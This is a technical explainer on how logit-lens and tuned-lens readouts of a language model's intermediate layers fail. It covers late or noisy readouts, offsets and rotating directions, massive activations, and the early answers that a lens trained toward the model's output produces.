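# How logit-lens readouts fail: early answers, disagreement with the model's output, and recurring tokens

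## What the logit lens computes

The logit lens is a method for reading a language model's internal state partway through its computation. A language model works out each next word in a few dozen successive steps, called layers, and converts its internal numbers into a choice of word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that same conversion to the numbers at a middle layer and returns a ranked list of words. nostalgebraist introduced the method in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020). It needs no training and takes a few lines of code. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) still describes it as a standard readout, but also notes its well-documented failure at middle layers.

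Researchers have reported three faults in these lists. The model's final answer can appear at a layer where the model is still working on an earlier step, though this is clearest in the lens's trained successors. The word at the top of the list often differs from the word the model produces. Certain words and word fragments also appear near the top on unrelated prompts.

### From text to scores

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches the logit lens to beginners, mentions that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist examined, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The current models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority,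 have vocabularies of between 128,256 and 262,144 tokens.

For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 the list is 1,600 numbers long. The layers then work on these vectors one after another. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never from later ones), and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms what each position holds by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that a whole layer does this:

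h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector as it enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is everything the layer adds. The vector that runs through the model this way is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a hidden state is the input token's original vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far.

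After the last layer, two fixed operations turn the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The first is the final normalisation (LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm, depending on the model), which rescales the vector so that its overall length no longer matters. The second multiplies the rescaled vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U. Each row of the matrix belongs to one token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the rescaled vector, so a token scores high when the hidden state points in its direction. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

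At every position in the prompt, the model predicts the next token. To generate text, it appends one token to the prompt and runs again on the longer text.

### The formula

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write the logit lens as

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens takes one hidden state, from any layer and any position, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Readout" refers to both these probabilities and the list of tokens ranked by them. At the last layer, the readout is exactly the model's output, because the formula is then the model's ordinary final step.

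Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the same formula from the other end. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the model's true output is the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix applied to h_ℓ plus all the updates still to come. Setting those later updates to zero leaves the logit lens. So the lens is the model with its remaining layers removed and nothing put in their place. (The trained successors do put something in their place.)

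Papers compute the logit lens in slightly different ways. Barez and colleagues give the formula without the normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, normalises any state that has not already been normalised. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) adds a bias term, one constant per token. nostalgebraist normalised the hidden states but left out the learned scaling that follows in GPT-2. Dividing a vector by its length changes how peaked the probabilities are but not the order of the tokens. A learned scaling can also change the order, because it stretches some of the 1,600 dimensions and shrinks others. Two papers can therefore report slightly different "logit lens" token lists for the same model.

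### The 2020 observations on GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, over a stretch of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and printed the top token at each position for every other layer. The early layers gave either nonsense ("Garland" is one of the examples) or shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register. By the middle of the network there was usually a fair guess, and the later layers refined it. Some passages lacked one or more of these phases.

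The intermediate layers' wrong predictions were often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the readouts included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", some layers ranked "oreceptor" first, but the model's final prediction was "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175", a middle layer had "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, while the real text continues with "billion". Convergence looked even smoother when lower-ranked tokens were included, because in most cases the model's final top token already ranked high by the middle layers, even where another token ranked above it.

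In a contrary example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that says people sometimes mean a state of matter by "plasma", then starts the next sentence with "Other times, when people say". The obvious next word is "plasma", and GPT-2 did predict it, but the word ranked low in the readouts at that position until the very last layers. The model must have had access to the word somewhere, since it reproduced it. A later addition to the post found a trace of it at the first "plasma", where the word is the input rather than the prediction, and where the readouts of later layers kept it at a strikingly high rank.

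nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the final conversion would give anything legible in the middle of a network. First, each layer adds to a running sum, so by default it changes the sum only a little, and the meaning of a direction tends to carry over from one layer to the next. Second, the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one large one. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. It also fits badly with an observation in the same post that the resemblance to the input token mostly disappears in one jump after the first layer.

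The post's evidence is a set of plots for a few passages and one family of models, without averages over a large body of text. The following year, nostalgebraist reported that the lens did much worse on GPT-Neo. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution that the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". Hidden states presumably hold information that no list of tokens would reveal.

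### How researchers score a readout

Plots of single passages do not settle how good a lens is, so later work relies on four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a token | Its place in the readout when the most probable token comes first | "France" is first, "Paris" third: "Paris" has rank 3 |
| Top-1 agreement | Share of positions where the readout's first token equals the model's own first choice | The two match at 340 of 1,000 positions: 34% |
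| KL divergence | Sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), with p the model's output probability and q the readout's; zero if the two distributions are identical | The model puts all its probability on "Paris", the readout gives "Paris" one eighth: 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats |
| pass@k | Share of known concepts that appear among the first k tokens of the readout at any layer | 20 of 50 concepts reach the first ten tokens at some layer: pass@10 is 40% |

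A token's rank means little without the size of the vocabulary. Rank 100 is in the top 0.2% for GPT-2 and, according to *Silent Dissent*, in the top 0.04 to 0.08% for current models. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) uses percentile rank as its main measure, which makes ranks comparable across vocabularies of different sizes.

Top-1 agreement and KL divergence both compare the readout with the model's own output, not with the text's actual next token. In the "175" example above, a readout that ranks a comma first counts as a match, and one that ranks "billion" first does not. KL divergence also changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a true distance. A commenter pointed this out to nostalgebraist, whose first plots had suggested a leap away from the input after layer one. The leap remained but was far smaller when measured from the input instead of from the output.

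Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) define pass@k in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They read 25 layers of each model, which gives a concept up to 250 places to appear under pass@10, so the measure is lenient. *Silent Dissent* uses a stricter measure, which averages over a range of layers fixed in advance and subtracts the rate at which an unrelated control concept appears.

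### What a readout can be evidence for

Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, using Llama-3.1-8B. One student, who wanted to know whether the model contains gender stereotypes, typed a series of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) and left the partner of "pilot" blank. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure what to conclude. Three conclusions are possible, and each needs different evidence.

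One interpretation is that if the model had produced its output at that layer, "steward" would have been among the likely words. Barez and colleagues describe the lens this way, and the claim is true by construction, because the readout is the output of the model with its later layers removed. But it is weaker than it sounds, because the shortened model was never trained to produce sensible text. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, says this is why the probabilities can be badly calibrated, especially in early layers, and uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

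Another is a prediction that the model will go on to output "steward", which was false here. Such predictions are easy to check against the model's actual output, and top-1 agreement and KL divergence measure how closely they match it over many positions. When a prediction is wrong, the lens may still have read the hidden state correctly. Later layers may have overwritten what was there, as seems to have happened with "million" and the comma in GPT-2.

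The student wanted to conclude that the model was using the concept of a steward at that layer, on its way to the answer. Most interpretability research seeks the same kind of conclusion. It usually tests for an intermediate concept, which the model must work out and which appears in neither the prompt nor the output. In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the model has to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red", and the logit lens shows both words in the upper layers. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* bases a test on such readouts. It gives models an arithmetic task with known intermediate values and tracks the probability of the correct value across layers. It treats a gradual rise as a sign of step-by-step computation and an unusually early appearance as a sign of a shortcut. That inference depends on the lens being accurate, because a lens that tends to show answers too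 early would make step-by-step computation look like a shortcut.

A readout alone cannot show that the model uses a piece of information, however high the token ranks. According to Barez and colleagues, it shows only that someone can recover the information from the hidden state, and the later layers may or may not use it. A model can also depend on information that never reaches the top of the list, as with "plasma". To test for use, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate the standard method, activation patching, with two prompts. One is about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the readout over the word "Tower" has "France" first and "Paris" third. The other asks for the city of the Colosseum, and the model answers "Rome". When they copied the hidden state from "Tower" into the second prompt at the same layer, the answer changed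 to "Paris". Because this replaces the whole hidden state, it shows that the state carries the location, but not whether the later layers read it along the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to "Paris".

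## Why an intermediate state may not fit the output layer

Because the logit lens leaves out every update still to come, its error has an exact form. Belrose and colleagues apply the update rule repeatedly, from a hidden state h_ℓ up to the last layer, L:

h_final = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1}) + … + F_L(h_L)

Write U_ℓ for everything after the first term, which is the sum of all later updates. Before the softmax, the model and the lens compute

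model: W_U norm(h_ℓ + U_ℓ)

logit lens: W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary replacement for U_ℓ, because nothing in training pushes the later updates to cancel out. U_ℓ also varies from text to text. It is the sum of its average over many texts and a remainder that depends on the particular state, and these two parts need different repairs.

Near the end of the network few updates remain, so dropping them usually has little effect. The last layers also have to write along the directions that W_U reads, because no later layer can convert their output. Earlier layers don't have this constraint. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no built-in basis, so a layer may store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation, and the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix it before it reaches the output.

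The main reason to expect the logit lens to work at earlier layers is the running sum, which by default carries directions from one layer to the next. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, concludes that intermediate states and the output vocabulary often share a basis, though less so in models whose representations rotate strongly across layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) measured eight models from the open Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families and found that, at every depth, a layer's update is nearly orthogonal to the state it is added to. Such an update hardly shrinks or reverses the state as a whole, but it can still cancel a small component of it, and a single concept may be such a component.

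An intermediate state is not guaranteed to produce a meaningful readout. *interpreting GPT* gives the counterexample of a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to the vector. The rotations lose no information and the outputs stay identical, but the intermediate readouts become nonsense. It is therefore impossible to tell from a model's outputs whether the lens will work on it.

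Lombardo and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked token at each layer matched the model's final prediction in the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. With a trained correction applied before the unembedding matrix W_U, the two matched at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onward, but with the plain logit lens they almost never matched until the final layers. The early layers already contained information about the final prediction, in a form that W_U could not decode without the correction.

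### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (0.8, 0.8) for "the". If we leave out normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state.

| State | Mars | red | the | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): Mars | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | Mars |
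| (0, 2): red | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | red |
| (5, 3): Mars plus an offset of (3, 3) | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | the |
| (3, 5): red plus the same offset | 3 | 5 | 6.4 | the |
| (0, 2): Mars, stored along the second axis | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | red |

In the third and fourth rows, every state at this layer includes an extra (3, 3), which later layers remove by adding a total of (−3, −3) whatever the text is about. The lens skips those updates, so the offset remains, and "the" ranks first because its vector points in the same direction as the offset. Subtracting (3, 3) from each state before the readout restores "Mars" and "red" as the top tokens.

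In the last row, the layer uses the second axis for Mars and the first for red. Later layers have to move Mars from (0, 2) to (2, 0), an update of (2, −2), and red from (2, 0) to (0, 2), an update of (−2, 2). If the two are equally common, these updates average to zero, so there is no offset to subtract, but swapping the two axes repairs the readout.

Neither repair fixes the other fault. Swapping the axes of (5, 3) gives (3, 5), which the lens still decodes as "the". If a layer has both faults, its Mars state is (3, 5), and subtracting only the offset leaves (0, 2), which the lens decodes as "red". This is arguably worse than "the", because a researcher would recognise "the" as noise, while "red" is plausible but wrong. On the prompt from the previous section, where the model has to work out Mars before it can answer "red", the model would seem to have reached its answer early. An affine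 map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, can make both repairs at once, and the tuned lens trains one such map for each layer.

### Later updates with a non-zero average

Belrose and colleagues give an argument for the offset but do not measure it. If the layers' average updates are far from zero, they add up to a constant that the network can come to rely on, and that constant is complete only after the last layer. An intermediate state lacks part of it, so the output layer never receives that kind of input in normal operation.

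More recent figures are strong evidence that the average update is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the hidden states of each vocabulary token and then averages over all tokens. The length of this overall average grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 in Google's Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the average combined update across those layers must therefore be at least 344 long, the difference between the two lengths. At GPT-2's last layer, a typical token's own average is only about 0.3 times 379, or roughly 114, away from the overall average, so the part all tokens share is about three times as large as the part that distinguishes them.

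Readouts get worse when the average state changes direction between layers as well as growing, and we cannot tell from its length alone whether it does. If the average only grew along one fixed direction, the final normalisation would remove much of the difference between an early and a late state. The averages also weight rare and common tokens equally, unlike averages over running text.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues split a trained tuned lens into its matrix and its constant. The matrix had little effect in layers 0 to 33, where the direction it assigned to a token had a cosine similarity of around 0.9 with the logit lens's direction for the same token (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). When they removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to almost zero, so nearly all of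 the trained correction in these layers was a constant that does not depend on the input.

That result is consistent with a missing offset, but also with another explanation. Training sets the constant to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's output. If little of that output can be predicted from an early state, the best constant reproduces the general frequencies of words, whether or not it resembles the average of the later updates. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the plain lens lacks the constant and favors certain tokens on every prompt, a tendency Belrose and colleagues measured as marginal bias.

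### Directions that change meaning between layers

The last row of the table describes a fault that is harder to measure, in which a layer stores a concept along a direction that W_U assigns to a different concept. Belrose and colleagues studied it by comparing the covariance matrices of every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI. A layer's covariance matrix records how strongly each number in the hidden state varies over many tokens, and which numbers vary together. They used a similarity score that ignores the matrices' overall scale. Two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those two removed, similarity fell smoothly as the number of layers between the pair increased. They also report that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, the only layer that W_U has to fit.

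Covariance drift is only indirect evidence that directions have changed meaning. A layer that adds new information changes the covariance even if every old direction keeps its meaning. Directions can also change meaning without changing the covariance. In the two-dimensional example, if Mars and red are equally common, swapping the axes exchanges the states (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the covariance does not change. The offset does not affect the covariance either, because covariance is computed around the mean.

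A second experiment on Pythia 12B makes the measure more convincing. Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for one layer and applied it, unchanged, to the states of another. This made the readout only slightly worse between neighbouring layers, but the damage tended to grow as the two layers' covariances became less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and damage was −0.78). At least in this model, then, one decoder tends to suit two layers less well the more the covariance drifts between them.

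For newer models, the best evidence comes from trained lenses instead of covariances. Lombardo and colleagues trained a correction for each layer of their eight models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They identified the residual-stream directions on which each correction matrix acts most strongly, then measured the angles between these sets of directions in consecutive layers. The sets change quickly in the early layers, barely change in the middle, and change quickly again toward the end. These three stretches take up an average of 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the layers, respectively. In deeper models, the middle stretch accounts for most of the additional layers.

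A mostly stable middle differs from smooth drift. It suggests that one correction could serve many of the middle layers, and that much of the translation into W_U's directions happens in the last fifth of the layers. The late change may look larger than it is, because the similarity score ignores the size of the correction. Little should be left to correct just before the output, so the strongest directions of a small correction may shift without much effect on a readout. The method also leaves out the constant term, so it does not measure offsets.

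The evidence on early layers conflicts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the trained correction there is nearly all constant, so a change of directions can explain little. But Lombardo and colleagues' lenses got 20% of text right at layer 1. A readout that ignores its input always ranks the same token first, and no single token makes up anywhere near 20% of text, so the matrix must contribute substantially in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. The difference in models may fully explain the conflict. Training may also matter. Belrose and colleagues' recipe starts each matrix at the identity, which changes nothing, so a matrix that is still close to the identity afterwards may only show that the training was short.

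*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* also describes middle layers that are readable only after a tuned lens rotates their states to match the output layer. Its model has layers built to restrict what each unit can represent, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary layers.

### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Outlier dimensions like the two in Pythia 12B also appear in other models. A rogue dimension is one of the hidden state's numbers that varies far more than the rest. A massive activation is a single enormous value, usually in the same few dimensions and on the first token of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying such dimensions, in GPT-2 in 2021. It traces massive activations to one layer, where the weights of the normalisation and the multilayer perceptron produce them, and says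 that residual connections then carry them to later layers.

These values can spoil a readout because a logit is a sum over all dimensions. If one dimension holds a value thousands of times larger than the others, even a tiny entry for that dimension in a token's output vector can outweigh all the other terms in the sum. The model's own output avoids this problem as long as the value is gone, or back to its usual size, by the final layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tracked the three largest dimensions through the residual stream of twelve open models, including Llama 3 8B and members of the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and found that they rise abruptly at one depth and fall abruptly at another. Between those depths, the states contain large values that the output layer was never trained to handle.

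It is less clear how large the values get. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, where they grow gradually toward the last layers. The Llama figure seems to contradict *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which found massive activations in the same model. The two papers may have measured different tokens, since a measurement that skips the first position would miss most massive activations. If so, a researcher who applies the logit lens to a word in the middle of a prompt may seldom encounter them, at least in Llama.

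Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, show that the hidden states of current models are spread very unevenly across directions. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, two directions account for 98% of the variance. The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen states is 0.99. A few first-token states could account for much of the variance figure, because variance squares each deviation and so gives extreme values disproportionate weight.

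The meaning of a text can lie outside the dominant directions. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell which of ten languages a state came from. In the affected layers of Qwen3, BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B, the classifiers did no better than chance when given only the dominant directions, but reached 96 to 99% accuracy when given the remaining ones. A readout driven by the dominant directions would miss this information, although the study did not test the logit lens.

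The states of Meta's OPT-6.7B are as similar to one another as Qwen3-8B's, with an average similarity of 0.99, but it takes 3,477 directions to cover 98% of their variance. So a model can have a large shared offset without a few dimensions dominating the variation, and the two causes need separate checks.

Removing the outliers from the model is not a simple fix. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel used only to produce the output. The outlier reappeared inside that channel, and a penalty that pushed the channel's values toward zero made the outlier stronger. Earlier work cited by Belrose and colleagues also found that deleting an outlier dimension can badly damage a model. These values seem to serve some function in the model. Their existence is well established, but their effect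 on logit-lens readouts is so far an inference. Belrose and colleagues say only that they might make the lens look worse than it should.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final normalisation brings every state to a standard size, and for an intermediate state this can distort the readout in two opposite ways.

Early states are much shorter vectors than final states. If GPT-2's averages are a guide, a state of length 35 becomes part of a final state of length 379, more than ten times as long. The lens scales the early state up to about the final state's length before computing the logits. A slight preference for one token, which would have little effect on the final sum, can then look like a confident prediction.

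A massive activation has the reverse effect. If the Mars state from the example gains a third number that no token's output vector uses, so that (2, 0) becomes (2, 0, 100), the normalisation divides by a length of about 100 instead of 2. Mars still ranks first, but its lead over red shrinks by a factor of 50, and the probabilities become almost even. The learned scaling that follows the division cannot undo this, because it applies the same factors to every state. Those factors also suit the usual sizes of the dimensions at the final layer, which may be quite different from their sizes 20 layers earlier.

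Because the division preserves only a state's direction, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) examines which directions the unembedding matrix amplifies most. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction raises the scores of punctuation and words such as "and", "the", "to" and "for", and the matrix amplifies it almost twice as much as the next. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the matrix amplifies the strongest direction nearly six times as much as the second. An offset that leaned even slightly along such a direction would act like (3, 3) in the example and push common tokens to the top. This effect is inferred from the formula, since the paper analyses only the weights and runs no text through the models. It does not show whether intermediate states lean this way or how much the rescaling distorts actual readouts.

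### One matrix for input and output

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to look up the vectors of the input tokens and to compute the output logits. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 also do this, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 use two separate matrices.

What the lens reads before the first layer depends on whether the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. With a shared matrix, the state at that point is essentially the input token's own output vector, so the readout puts nearly all its probability on the input token. With separate matrices, this does not happen. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input and output vectors in a version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices and found an average cosine similarity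 of 0.012, which means the vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. The unembedding matrix cannot decode such a state until some layer has mapped it into the output space.

Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers were harder to read in models that share one matrix between input and output, even though input and output then use the same directions. They trained tuned lenses on pairs of models and measured how far the readouts remained from the model's output. At the input layer, the distance was about 9.2 bits for the version of OLMo-1B with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits for the version with separate matrices. For Qwen3-4B (shared) and Qwen3-8B (separate), the distances were about 25 and 12 bits. The gap between the Qwen3 models had largely closed by around layer 10.

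Their explanation is that training shapes the shared matrix for its use as an output layer, so the early layers have to work with vectors suited to output instead of input. During the first 1,000 training steps, about 70% of the training signal that reached the matrix came from its output use. To test the explanation, they trained a model with the input side's signal multiplied by five. The matrix became more similar to a separate input matrix, but only slightly, with similarity rising from 0.216 to 0.222.

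The lens measurements are less solid than they look. Each comparison uses a single pair of training runs, the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, and the two Qwen3 models differ in size. The figure of 25 bits is also suspiciously high. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a readout that gave every token the same probability would be at most 17.2 bits from the model's output. A trained lens that does worse than that has not finished learning, and all the lenses in a comparison were trained for the same number of steps. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how long a lens takes to unlearn the echo of the input token, a problem that doesn't arise with separate matrices. Lopardo and colleagues used only the tuned lens, so the effect of a shared matrix on the plain logit lens beyond the first layer is still unmeasured.

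## Answers that appear before the steps that lead to them

To name the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, a model should first work out "Mars" and then "red". Sometimes a readout shows "red" at layers where "Mars" should appear, which is called answer skipping. The model may have reached "red" without first working out "Mars", or the lens may have produced "red" too early.

The evidence for skipping comes mainly from the tuned lens. The plain logit lens more often shows answers late.

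### Three lenses on the same six prompts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: the logit lens, the tuned lens and their own Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens multiplies a layer's state by that layer's average first-order effect on the final state, then applies the output layer. They numbered the layers from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the network.

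On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The J-lens had "color" at the top, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 its top tokens were fragments such as "vah" and "valea", even at layers where the tuned lens already ranked "red" first.

Another prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The logit lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer, while the tuned lens went straight to the Chinese answer. A third prompt tells the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Both the logit lens and the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the model writes neither number. The next token here is the rest of the word "crookedly", so this is good evidence that the logit lens can show more than a prediction of the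 next token.

The other prompts are the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, a face drawn in text characters, and a rhyming couplet. On the protein and the face, the J-lens showed a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens showed mostly noise at every depth. The tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence on the protein, and whitespace on the face and the couplet. Neither the letter nor the whitespace answers a question, so answer skipping seems to be one case of a more general fault, which is that the tuned lens shows the next token. On the Mars prompt, the next token happens to be the answer.

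The intermediate concepts sometimes remain visible in the tuned lens. "Mars", "big" and "nine" appeared at lower ranks in some layers, so a researcher may find such concepts by looking at the ten highest-ranked tokens instead of only the top one.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore criticize the tuned lens for skipping intermediate steps and the plain logit lens for noise in the early layers. They found the tuned lens less useful for studying internal computation than either the logit lens or their own lens. But they have a stake in the comparison, and they chose its six prompts to illustrate the two faults. It shows what the faults look like but not how common they are, although their recovery scores over many more prompts agree with it. Petrowitsch and colleagues repeat the criticism of the tuned lens but do not test it.

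### The plain logit lens on multi-step tasks

There is little direct evidence that the plain logit lens shows answers before the intermediate concepts that lead to them. Few studies record when both first appear. Studies that come close to doing so mostly find that the intermediate concept appears first, as expected.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives one example from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and the answer, "eight", at layer 29. The J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, so the logit lens shows the intermediate concept later than the J-lens does, but still before the answer.

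Questions like this one are called two-hop questions because the model has to chain two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a small model that runs its states through the same layers repeatedly. By layer 5, the state at an earlier position already represented the intermediate entity, and the probability of the answer began to rise at layer 6. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used a three-layer model that takes six internal steps instead of writing out its reasoning. In a task with one intermediate value, the logit lens gave that value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 during those steps. This shows that the value was present before the model answered, but not whether it appeared in the readouts before the answer did.

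Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that earlier studies of two-hop questions using the logit lens and patching also found the intermediate entity before the answer. They caution that most of these studies used fixed question templates.

The largest count comes from arithmetic. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B expressions with three numbers, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the model has to get 9 before 11. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 correctly. In 2,799 of those, or 63.6%, the intermediate result was the logit lens's top token at some layer between 16 and 27. Some of these matches may be echoes of the prompt, because the numbers run from 1 to 9 and a step like 3 * 1 gives a number already in it. They also did not report when the final answer first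 appeared, which matters more for whether the model skips steps. In the remaining 36%, the model may have skipped the step or the lens may have missed it.

Three studies of addition did track the final answer, and all of them found that the logit lens shows it late:

- *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) gave 1,000 sums to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The correct sum first reached the top of the readout between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 28. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the hidden states, could identify the sum by layers 16 to 19.
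- *All for One* (2025) found that the correct answer to mental arithmetic entered the top three tokens at around layer 24 of Llama 3 8B.
- *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports over 80% accuracy for probes from about layer 24, while the logit lens found little until layer 30.

A lens that shows answers this late is unlikely to make a step-by-step computation look like a shortcut, but it may well make a real shortcut look like late computation. The lateness also limits what we can conclude when the logit lens shows no skipping. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens showed skipping between layers 38 and 58, but the logit lens could not decode the state at all in those layers, so it could hardly have shown an answer too early there.

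For multiple-choice questions, I know of no comparable result to set beside these.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) followed the answer options through four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, but they used the tuned lens rather than the logit lens.

### Why training toward the output produces early answers

Training fits the tuned lens's affine map at each layer to the model's output. Write p_x for the model's output distribution at a position in text x, h_x for the hidden state there, and q for the readout. Training minimises the KL divergence averaged over many texts:

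loss = E_x[ Σ_t p_x(t) log p_x(t) ] − E_x[ Σ_t p_x(t) log q(t | h_x) ]

The map has no influence on the first term, so training can reduce the loss only through the second. If several texts lead to the same state h, the best possible readout for that state is the average of the model's outputs over those texts:

q*(t | h) = E[ p_x(t) | h_x = h ]

This formula includes what the model outputs afterwards, but not what the state represents. If the model mostly outputs "red" after states that hold "Mars", the loss is lowest when the map sends "Mars" to "red". On the colour prompt, the model is not about to write "Mars", so any probability the lens gives to "Mars" increases the loss.

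In ordinary text, of course, a state that holds "Mars" may also precede "rover" or "orbit". An affine map can still arrive at "red", because it adds up the contributions of different parts of the state. Suppose that the state holds "Mars" and, separately, the information that a colour word comes next. With invented numbers, and leaving out normalisation and the rest of the vocabulary, the logits might be:

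| Part of the state | red | blue | rover | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A colour word comes next | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 83% | 11% | 4% | 2% |

The model combines the planet with the question only in later layers, but the map has already performed that step. The readout predicts the output well and gives a false picture of how far the model's computation has progressed. "Mars" is still fourth in the list, and Gurnee and colleagues similarly found it at lower ranks.

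Probes can mislead in the same way. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the intermediate result of their expressions well from just after the first layer, long before the logit lens showed anything. But the model may not have done the calculation by then. When two digits are drawn uniformly from 1 to 9, a linear function of the digits explains 88% of the variance in their product, so a probe that can read the digits can approximate the product even if the model hasn't multiplied them. The same doubt applies to the probes in the addition studies, although those succeeded only from the middle layers onward.

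If training minimises squared error instead of KL divergence, the best map has an exact formula. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives its matrix as Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, where y is the final state the map predicts. The matrix depends only on how the two states vary together, not on whether later layers use a given part of h. Gurnee and colleagues similarly call the tuned lens's training objective correlational rather than causal, and they blame this for the skipping.

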